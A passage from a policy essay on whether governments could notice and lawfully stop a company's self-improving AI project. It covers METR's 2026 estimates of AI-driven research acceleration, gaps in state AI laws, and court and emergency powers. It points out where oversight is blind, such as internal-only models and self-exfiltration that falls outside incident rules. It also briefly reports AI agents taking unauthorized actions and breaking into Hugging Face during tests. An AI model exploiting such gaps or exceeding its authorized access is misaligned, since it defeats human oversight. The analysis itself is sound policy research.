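His figure of a million is less fanciful as a number of workers than as a speed-up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that once AI systems can do expert-level research for about what today's systems cost to run, one frontier developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A million of them working at human speed for 72 hours would also put in about 8,200 years of work. They would get less done than one mind thinking for 8,200 years, because they would duplicate each other's efforts, wait for each other's results and compete for the same chips.

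### One company or a whole industry

Kuipers's laboratory has no rivals close behind it. In a series of blog posts in late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over whether such a lead was realistic. The posts were later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It sells little, keeps its main improvements to itself, and plans to go on improving until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries at once. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools do improve one another, he wrote, but bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of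 the world economy.

Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if any small group could have pulled far ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, it was this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

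Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project lacked what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A mouse makes an engineer's work easier but does not change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own design changes the designer itself. Hanson was not sure he understood the concept, and did not see why AIs would build on their own successes any faster than human teams with good tools.

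This dispute is partly about where a government should look. If Hanson is right that many firms advance together and ideas leak between them, officials can follow the trend from outside. But if Yudkowsky is right, one organisation could do the decisive work before anyone else notices. Yudkowsky also mentioned that others who had considered the subject looked to an outside force to limit the winners. He said its success would depend on how well it monitored them and how effectively and quickly it enforced its limits.

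The evidence from 2026 partly supports both. AI companies do use their best models in-house before selling them, much as UberTool would have. But several firms have similar capabilities, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites an estimate that openly published models are only four months behind the best closed ones. These gaps are far smaller than the 700-year lead imagined for a single laboratory by Friday evening.

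### How far self-improvement has got

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic published in September 2026 of how much of its own research its model Claude leads. The share was about 1 percent early in the year. "Leads" means that the AI completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Because the estimate measures who does the work, it could rise steeply without the field moving any faster, for instance if the AI took over tasks that had never delayed the research. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace at the time.

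Two months later an outside estimate came from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, after it spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty.

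METR also cautioned that the index it used favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. It added that people still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants, and that a change of method can cause a burst of progress without a feedback loop. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

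Whether the process can keep itself going is a separate matter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone can keep speeding up progress, with no growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Their test multiplies three quantities:

(return on research) × (extra research effort per point of AI capability) × (points of capability from better algorithms) > 1

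They estimate the first at about 1, since research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for each roughly 2.7-fold increase in efficiency. The second therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least about 15 percent more productive.

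They then roughly estimated the true figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported in spring 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. That is a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated, so the true figure was probably lower still, but they also think it is rising.

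METR's November findings make that last point more pressing. The Indian Express reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. By the formula above, a doubling would pass the threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. This is weak evidence because it comes from informal polls and interviews, and researchers who write code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for chips. But if even half of the reported gain is real, the September estimate is probably out of date.

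*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* examines what would happen once AI does all AI research. Its central quantity is r, the return on research effort. If r is below 1, progress slows as good ideas become harder to find, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates. Estimates for three areas of AI research fall between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. That is a big assumption, because shortages of chips or data, or a few tasks that only people can do, might slow progress. METR, however, did not see evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic.

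A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Time horizons have lately doubled about every four months. If the best model can do a 16-hour task now and this trend continues, the best model in a year could do a task that takes a person three weeks of work, and in two years one that takes about six months. This agrees fairly well with the tentative extrapolation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

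None of this supports an interval of 72 hours, but an interval of months is harder to rule out. The hypothetical state in the first section needed 185 days to respond. In that time, a company moving at 1.9 times its old pace makes progress that used to take almost a year. At ten times today's pace, it would make progress that now takes five years.

### What officials can see

Officials today have at least heard of superhuman AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* asks for attention at the highest levels of government, and its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in the field, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The second premise is therefore weak if it means that nobody in power will know about the danger in general, but much stronger if it means that officials will not know when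 a particular project has become dangerous.

The two government bodies that come closest to knowing are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both test frontier models, largely by agreement with the companies and in some cases before release. They can find out whether a model breaks into computer systems or gives useful help with a weapon, and observe how it behaves. In August 2026 the British institute published an incident report about agents that took unauthorized actions during its own cyber tests. The British institute belongs to the science ministry, while the American body belongs to the Commerce Department, so the American body is at least close to officials who have ordered a company to withdraw models.

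A test of this kind shows what one model can do on the day it is tested. Self-improvement depends on what a company does with the model afterwards, including how many experiments it runs and how much computing power the model gets, and on how much sooner the next model arrives. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside seeing it. It finds that existing reporting rules, including those in California, New York and the EU, either do not adequately cover this internal use or do not specify what companies should measure.

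Testing only the models about to go on sale could mislead officials. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that the acceleration becomes visible only when you include the models Anthropic has kept to itself. Someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that there was a single jump followed by the usual trend. An institute that saw only those models could test them correctly and still tell its minister that nothing unusual was happening.

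METR's work gives some idea of how long it takes to do better. Its researchers had access for 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October, compared with the 60 days that the hypothetical state allowed for understanding. They were specialists, the company had invited them in, and they could see benchmark scores for unreleased models. Even so, The Indian Express reports that two of Anthropic's new internal models finished training during the assessment, one in August or September and the other in September or October.

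The results also came late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. It agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that Anthropic's public report in August had "overall understate[d]" the acceleration. An official who relied on the public report would have been reassured when the models may already have crossed the threshold.

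A similar disagreement had arisen in May, when METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised a staff survey for its sample size and framing, among other things, and said the overall argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it.

Officials also have to take much on trust. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder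 to check, but feared "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His reason is serious, and it creates a problem for Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. Leaks between companies would help keep any one of them from getting far ahead, but a careful company would try to prevent leaks, and the secrecy this requires keeps the public and most officials uninformed. A confidential report to a government would avoid some of this, provided the government could keep it secret.

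Governments that wait for a clear warning sign may never get one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that improvement begins to amplify itself when a research system crosses a stability boundary, rather than when the AI reaches a particular level of intelligence. On this account, two companies could have equally capable models but only one be past the boundary, because its gains from using AI outpace the growing difficulty of further research. Existing evaluations measure parts of this feedback loop, but they do not yet show how much a better AI researcher speeds up the next round of development.

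### Years of warning

The best reply to the second premise is that the danger will come with warning. In a soft takeoff, officials would have years of published measurements, accidents and arguments before anything became irreversible. Much of this has already happened. Between 2023 and 2026, AI systems went from doing tasks that take a person seconds to doing tasks that take hours or days. Companies publish how much of their research they have automated, and outside reviewers have begun to check the figures. If a takeoff lasts several years from here, a government could miss the first few signs and still have time to respond to a later one.

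But years of warning help less than they seem to when AI ability is growing exponentially. Suppose a measure of that ability doubles every four months and will reach a dangerous level in two years. It is below 2 percent of that level today, will be at 12.5 percent in a year, and will reach half only four months before it gets there. A state that needs 185 days to act has to begin when the measure is at about 35 percent of the dangerous level, without knowing what that level is.

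Institutions have a poor record of predicting exponential growth. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives two examples. Epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu, and the International Energy Agency spent more than a decade predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or fall. Solar kept growing at roughly 25 percent a year, or about ninefold every ten years. The agency had the data each time, so more data would probably not have helped.

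People who have studied AI closely also disagree about what the evidence means:

- Experts surveyed in 2025 gave a median 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple in speed by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8 percent.
- Jack Clark put the chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent in May 2026.
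- The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, named its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).
- Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed research up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, Mowshowitz writes.

METR's report also left the matter unsettled. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it showed that Anthropic had probably crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and promised a separate report on where the company stood against that policy. A minister who wanted to wait could cite either the uncertainty or the promised report as a reason.

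Politicians can also agree that something is happening but disagree about whether to slow it down. The Indian Express reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Trump could hardly have missed the warning, but he drew a different conclusion, and his view matters more than most in the United States.

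The reply that a soft takeoff would give governments time is therefore incomplete, because they might not use it. But the objection is also limited, because officials can act without agreeing on a theory of intelligence explosions, and they can change their minds quickly. In March 2020, many governments that had hesitated for weeks closed schools and borders within days.

### Procedures that start late

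Much of what makes a government slow is work it could do beforehand, though the third premise treats its speed as fixed. A legislature that begins drafting when the sign appears will probably be too late if the interval is only a few months, since new laws usually take longer. Winter and Bullock list the main preparations: recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and information-sharing, and designing legal authorities that are flexible but still lawful. This takes years, and they expect that a state that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late.

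They draw a more hopeful conclusion from this than Smigrodzki did. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but to have staff, information and a power that they can use if needed. Their warning supports the third premise for a state that has prepared nothing, but it is no reason to think that every state must be unprepared.

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 is a partial exception, because it took effect without a new law. But it covered models that were on sale, not a model that a company is using privately to build the next one. In the private case, the third premise depends on whether an official has the power to halt the work and whether anyone with access to the company will tell that official in time. If the hypothetical state already had the authority it needed, it would take 95 days to act, which is fast enough for a four-month interval but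 far too slow for Kuipers's weekend.

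## Whether building such an AI is against the law

The hypothetical state needed 90 days to obtain authority, but an old argument holds that its police could never obtain any, because police enforce laws and no law forbids building a self-improving AI. If so, even a fast and well-informed force would have no grounds to act.

Suppose a detective hears of the project on its first day, understands it perfectly and asks a judge for a search warrant. An American judge needs probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and federal law does not make it a crime to build an AI that might end the world. In the timing condition, D and U are zero and E might take an afternoon, but A has no upper limit, because it lasts until a legislature acts.

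The argument rests on the principle that people may do whatever the law has not forbidden. Without it, nobody could know in advance what they might be imprisoned for, and officials could jail people they disliked and find a justification afterwards. The US Constitution therefore bars Congress and the states from passing ex post facto laws, which punish acts that were lawful when people did them. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights contains a similar rule. If a company trains a model on Monday and Congress outlaws the training on Friday, no court can punish the company for the training it did on Monday.

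The ban on retroactive criminal laws protects builders from punishment for what they did before a new law took effect, but it does not protect the project. Congress could still make it a crime to continue the training, or even to keep the model, after that date. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court let Georgia seize liquor that a man had lawfully bought before the state banned possession, because his offence was keeping it afterwards.

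Legislators might not act before an AI does harm. *Is independent AI research likely to continue to be legal?*, a 2010 post by NancyLebovitz on the online forum LessWrong, raised the possibility of a ban. One reply pointed out that even in fiction people outlaw AI only after it has done damage, and another participant agreed that legislatures seldom pass laws against hypothetical harms. Britain did pass such a law in 2001, making it a crime to place a cloned human embryo in a woman although nobody had produced a cloned child, but so far the forum's prediction that a ban would not precede harm has held for AI.

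### What the American rules require

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement | Forbids building a self-improving AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | in force | none for developers; sets up a voluntary testing scheme | no |
| California SB 53 | in force | publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | no |
| New York RAISE Act | takes effect 1 January 2027 | much the same, plus a filed disclosure statement | no, if a large developer has filed and paid |
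| Illinois SB 315 | mostly takes effect 1 January 2027 | much the same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | no |
| White House Accord | voluntary | internal controls and outside review | no |

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It directs officials to design a voluntary scheme through which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That disclaimer covers only section 3, although the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026) describes the whole order as ruling out mandatory licensing. Section 5 leaves agencies every power that statutes already give them. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic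 to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

The voluntary scheme could also miss self-improving AI projects. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which models the scheme covers, so a model that was very good at AI research but mediocre at hacking might never qualify.

California went further with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter version, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Large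 developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks of using their models in-house. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

The closest thing to a duty to stop is a company's own promise, in its framework, to pause training when a model passes some threshold. Continuing after that point would break California law. But the company can withdraw the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

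The definition of an incident also leaves a gap. Losing control of a model counts as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that copied itself to an outside server and hurt nobody would probably not count, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Robin Hanson's UberTool, which sells little and keeps its best tools to itself, would have almost no duties to the state. Its sales would be too low to make it a large developer, however much its investors had put in, so it would not need a framework or have to send summaries of in-house risk. It would have to publish a transparency report only when it released a model to outsiders. It would still have to report incidents, but it could not be punished under the penalty clause for failing to, because that clause applies only to large developers.

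New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill. According to BillTrack50, a site that summarises legislation, it prohibited deploying a frontier model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even that version would not have stopped a company from building a model for its own use, because the ban applied only to deployment. In March 2026 New York replaced it with the present *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). The new version cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and closely follows California's law, though it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days.

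*Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. Unlike a licensing rule, the section does not let the regulator refuse a dangerous project. A developer that ignores the requirement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year, plus whatever it owes.

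Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits, while Illinois will require one every year from 2028, with rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors will check whether a company has kept to its own standards. A company with permissive standards could therefore pass while running an alarming project, although an outsider would at least have had access to the company.

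The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September, is even weaker. It recommends internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding". Perez found nothing in it about halting a system.

Congress could change this by passing a bill like the one from Sanders and Casar. Under the House version, some reckless breaches would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. The Standard reported in November that neither chamber's version had become law.

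### Seven instruments out of forty

The same gap appears abroad. Perez surveyed forty instruments written to govern AI, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and company policies, and found that seven had a binding requirement to stop something.

| Instrument | What it can stop | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | risky systems in use, and models on the market | mostly a finding of risk or non-compliance |
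| California's AI Transparency Act | a licensee's use of a system | the licensee disables the labelling of AI-made content |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | a service | refusal to correct violations, or serious circumstances |
| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | a service | a major security threat, or refusal to correct violations |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | a running system | imminent harm to life or body |
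| Korea's Framework Act on AI | an operator's violation, which may mean its service | a finding that the operator breached its safety duties |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | a running system | a serious incident |

None of these is aimed at a company's decision to develop a model. Perez found promises to delay development in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 and in the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but none of those promises has legal force.

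Korea's older act comes closest to letting the government order a shutdown before harm occurs. The head of any central government agency can require a developer to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the developer must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the act only lets the science minister recommend that developers build a shutdown function. Perez doubts that the power to order a shutdown would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole government with no dedicated institution to support it. It would also be hard to show that harm was imminent while a model was still training and nobody knew what it could do.

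Perez's count shows how little AI law deals with stopping, but it is a poor measure of what governments can do because it excludes laws, such as vehicle codes, that regulate older activities AI has since entered. The export-control order to Anthropic in June did not come from any of the forty instruments.

### What nuclear law has that AI law lacks

American law treats nuclear weapons very differently. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it is a crime for anyone outside the government's own programme to possess an atomic weapon or knowingly take part in developing or making one. Since 2004, the minimum sentence has been 25 years. Attempting or conspiring to do any of this is also a crime, so the FBI could arrest people who had agreed to build a bomb and had begun looking for plutonium. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the bomb would have worked or that the builders meant to use it.

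Congress made early arrests possible in the Atomic Energy Act by defining atomic weapons, controlling the materials and requiring licences. The act defines an atomic weapon as a device using atomic energy whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device. It restricts plutonium and enriched uranium, so police can act on an unauthorised stock of either before anyone has built anything. Reactors and enrichment plants need licences, and running a reactor without one is illegal even if the reactor is safe. Police therefore only need to check for a licence and can leave the technical questions to the regulator.

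AI law has a rough version of the definition, a threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run. Inspectors could check that figure against a company's chips and electricity bills, but it measures the size of the run, not whether the resulting model can improve its successor. A large but harmless model could therefore fall above the line and an efficient seed AI below it. The other two parts are missing. An American company needs no licence to buy AI chips for use in the United States and no permit to train a model with them, although selling the chips to some countries does require a licence.

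Filling those gaps would burden more legitimate buyers than it did for nuclear weapons, because few businesses ever wanted enriched uranium, whereas many customers with no interest in self-improvement buy AI chips. Brian Atkins once asked how police would permit commercial research while preventing the dangerous kind. The licensing office would face the same problem, but it could ask for evidence in advance and refuse a doubtful application, which a police officer cannot do.

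### Crimes along the way

A project might also break an ordinary law while building the AI, as the inventor in Michael Wiik's joke broke copyright law. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under the federal statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. Prosecutors could use those statutes against a team that stole computing time from a cloud provider or lied to its investors about what it was building.

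These laws are much harder to apply to an accident. The computer-intrusion statute generally requires that a person knowingly or intentionally gained access without permission. OpenAI took four days to trace its agents' break-in at Hugging Face to its own test, which suggests that it hadn't planned the intrusion, and prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent.

Export rules can apply inside a laboratory, because under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it. The June directive therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees. If such an order applied to an unreleased model, it could take many of the researchers off the project. That would slow the work, but it would not make it a crime for the remaining staff to continue.

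A regulator can sometimes order a developer to destroy a model because of how the developer made it. Perez describes Everalbum, a photo company that trained face-recognition models on its users' pictures without proper consent. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the company to delete both the models and the face data. A self-improving AI trained on unlawfully collected data might face the same order. However, the commission had to rely on Everalbum's sworn statement that it had complied.

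The most ambitious charge would be reckless endangerment. New York and many other states punish people who recklessly create a serious risk of death or injury, even if no one is hurt, but California has no general offence of this kind. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Some AI executives have warned in public that their technology could kill everyone, which would help a prosecutor show that they were aware of the risk. But the prosecutor would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that this particular training run created the risk, and expert witnesses would disagree about that.

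All of these routes depend on something other than self-improvement, and most work only if the builder makes a mistake. The police may have nothing to charge a careful company with if it has lawful data, honest accounts and American staff, and such a company may be just as likely to succeed as a careless one.

### Asking a judge to stop it

A court can use an order called an injunction to forbid an activity that breaks no criminal law. To get one before trial in a federal court, the person suing must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour it. Perez cites the Supreme Court's 2008 ruling in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, which rejected a "possibility" of irreparable harm as too lenient a test. This can make it hard to get an injunction against a catastrophic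 risk, because even a 10 percent chance of human extinction, which would alarm most people, is not "likely" on an ordinary reading.

People have already sued over a technology they thought might destroy the world. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN was completing near Geneva. They feared it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, and argued that the American agencies helping to pay for it had skipped a required environmental review. The judge dismissed the case that September because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and did not control the project.

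A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of Wagner's suit in 2010, mainly because he lacked standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must face a concrete and imminent injury that the defendant causes and the court can remedy. The judges considered Wagner's fear speculative. They also noted that CERN ran the collider, so an American environmental review would not have prevented the harm he feared. The courts never had to decide whether the physics was right. By the time of the ruling, the collider had been running, on and off, for almost two years.

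European courts also refused to intervene. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request in August 2008, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint in 2010. The German judges held that the complainant had to give a coherent account of how the experiment could cause the feared damage, however great that damage might be. Without this requirement, anyone could stop any experiment by imagining a large enough disaster.

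A suit against an AI company would be stronger in some ways than the collider suit. The company would be within the court's reach and would control the project. The collider's physicists could point out that cosmic rays had produced similar collisions for billions of years without harm, but no comparable reassurance exists for self-improving AI. Some of the company's own staff might also testify for the plaintiff. Standing would still be a problem for a private citizen, because the danger is speculative until it arrives and everyone on Earth shares it.

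A state attorney general would have less trouble with standing and could sue in a state court for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's safety. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Supreme Court of Illinois ordered a company to close a chemical-waste site and dig up the waste, even though the company had state permits. The court based its decision partly on the harm the site was likely to cause in future. Judge Howard Ryan wrote separately that when the possible harm is severe, a court should require a lower probability of it before intervening. People worried about AI would want a rule close to this one, but Ryan was writing only for himself, not for the court.

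The Wilsonville trial took 104 days of hearings, and the court ruled nearly 15 months after the trial opened. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, sometimes on the day of the request, if the evidence is ready. Perez concludes that courts and agencies are least able to handle a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act. A judge asked to halt a training run on its third day would probably have little evidence beyond the company's test results and the testimony of two opposing experts.

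### Code as speech

The First Amendment limits what an American legislature could ban to close these gaps. It protects speech, and courts are most hostile to prior restraint, which means blocking speech before it is published. Computer code is written language as well as instructions for a machine, so a ban on writing or sharing an AI program could be challenged as a prior restraint.

The leading cases concern encryption. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish strong encryption software on the internet, because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rule so he could publish a program he had written. A district judge held in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed and struck down the licensing rule as a prior restraint, because the rule gave officials almost unlimited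 discretion and did not provide for prompt review by a judge. The full court then withdrew the panel's decision and agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case and lost in the trial court. The Sixth Circuit revived it in 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court said the government may regulate what code does when it runs, if the regulation serves an important interest and restricts speech no more than necessary.

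*Junger* would probably allow a good deal of AI regulation. A paper explaining a better training method is plainly speech, and a law against publishing it would face the strictest test. Running 100,000 chips for a month is much more like operating a factory. Model weights fall in between, and the Sixth Circuit's reasoning fits them poorly because programmers do not read billions of numbers to learn each other's ideas. No Supreme Court decision settles whether weights are speech.

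Danger can sometimes justify even a prior restraint, a court order that blocks publication in advance. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly infringing the magazine's rights would do less harm than a mistake in its favor that might lead to nuclear annihilation. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the article appeared that November.

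*United States v. Progressive* gives some support to restricting research on self-improving AI, because Judge Warren put the possible end of the world ahead of the freedom to publish. However, the case ended before an appeals court could review his decision. Warren could also apply the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design even when private citizens work it out independently, and lets the government ask a court to prevent violations. A judge asked to suppress a paper on recursive self-improvement in December 2026 would have no such statute to apply.

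### Police and the rest of the state

No American law makes it a crime to build a self-improving AI, so police who arrived at the laboratory without evidence of another offence would have to leave. The argument that building one is legal is therefore correct about ordinary policing, but concluding that the state could do nothing assumes that it acts only through criminal law.

A government can dismantle a dangerous project without convicting its builder of a crime. In 1994 police in Michigan stopped David Hahn, a 17-year-old who had been trying to build a nuclear reactor out of smoke detectors and other household goods, and found radioactive material in his car. Prosecutors never charged him. The following June, workers from the Environmental Protection Agency took his garden shed apart and sent it away in sealed drums under a hazardous waste cleanup law, which gave them authority over the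 material without requiring a conviction.

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic also accused nobody of a crime. It relied on national-security authorities, although the government has not published the directive or stated its precise legal basis. Such powers might also cover an unreleased model that a company was using to build its successor, but that depends on the wording of statutes that Congress mostly wrote for other emergencies. Legal authority did not make the government act quickly in Hahn's case, where the Michigan clean-up came about ten months after the police stopped his car.

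## The case that governments already have the power to stop it

A government might still stop a self-improving AI project even if it cannot arrest anyone for building one. Many people expect that it would. They think officials who believe a project threatens national security will find a power that roughly fits, use it, and leave the legal argument for later.

Wiik's 2001 joke about the arrested inventor relied on governments already having this power, and Sandberg's marines did not need a statute on AI either. In 2023 The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argued that the president could immediately declare a national emergency and then put government directors on the boards of OpenAI, DeepMind and their competitors, with a right to read every internal document on AI development. "Companies will not screw with the White House," an anonymous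 source said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), after the government had forced two models off the market.

For this to work, some statute has to be broad enough to make the order look lawful, and the company has to obey before a judge decides whether the order is lawful.

### Powers written for something else

In July 2024 the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, reviewed the federal powers that could apply to frontier AI in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The institute broadly concluded that the government could not license AI chips, training and release without a new statute. But licensing a whole industry is a much bigger job than stopping one company, so some of the powers it listed are still worth examining.

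Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president demand information from companies. President Biden relied on the act in a 2023 order that made AI developers report on their training runs, security and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Section 708 protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. LawAI thinks such an agreement could include a joint pause in training.

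Title I of the act comes closest to a power to halt training. It lets the government move its own orders to the front of a supplier's queue and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. LawAI suggests that officials could try to reserve scarce AI chips for companies that meet safety conditions, or order companies that don't to put other work first. A company ordered to spend three months running weather models for the government, for example, would have few chips left for improving its AI. But no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and LawAI considers this use unlikely. During the Covid pandemic, the government used the act to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to restrict production.

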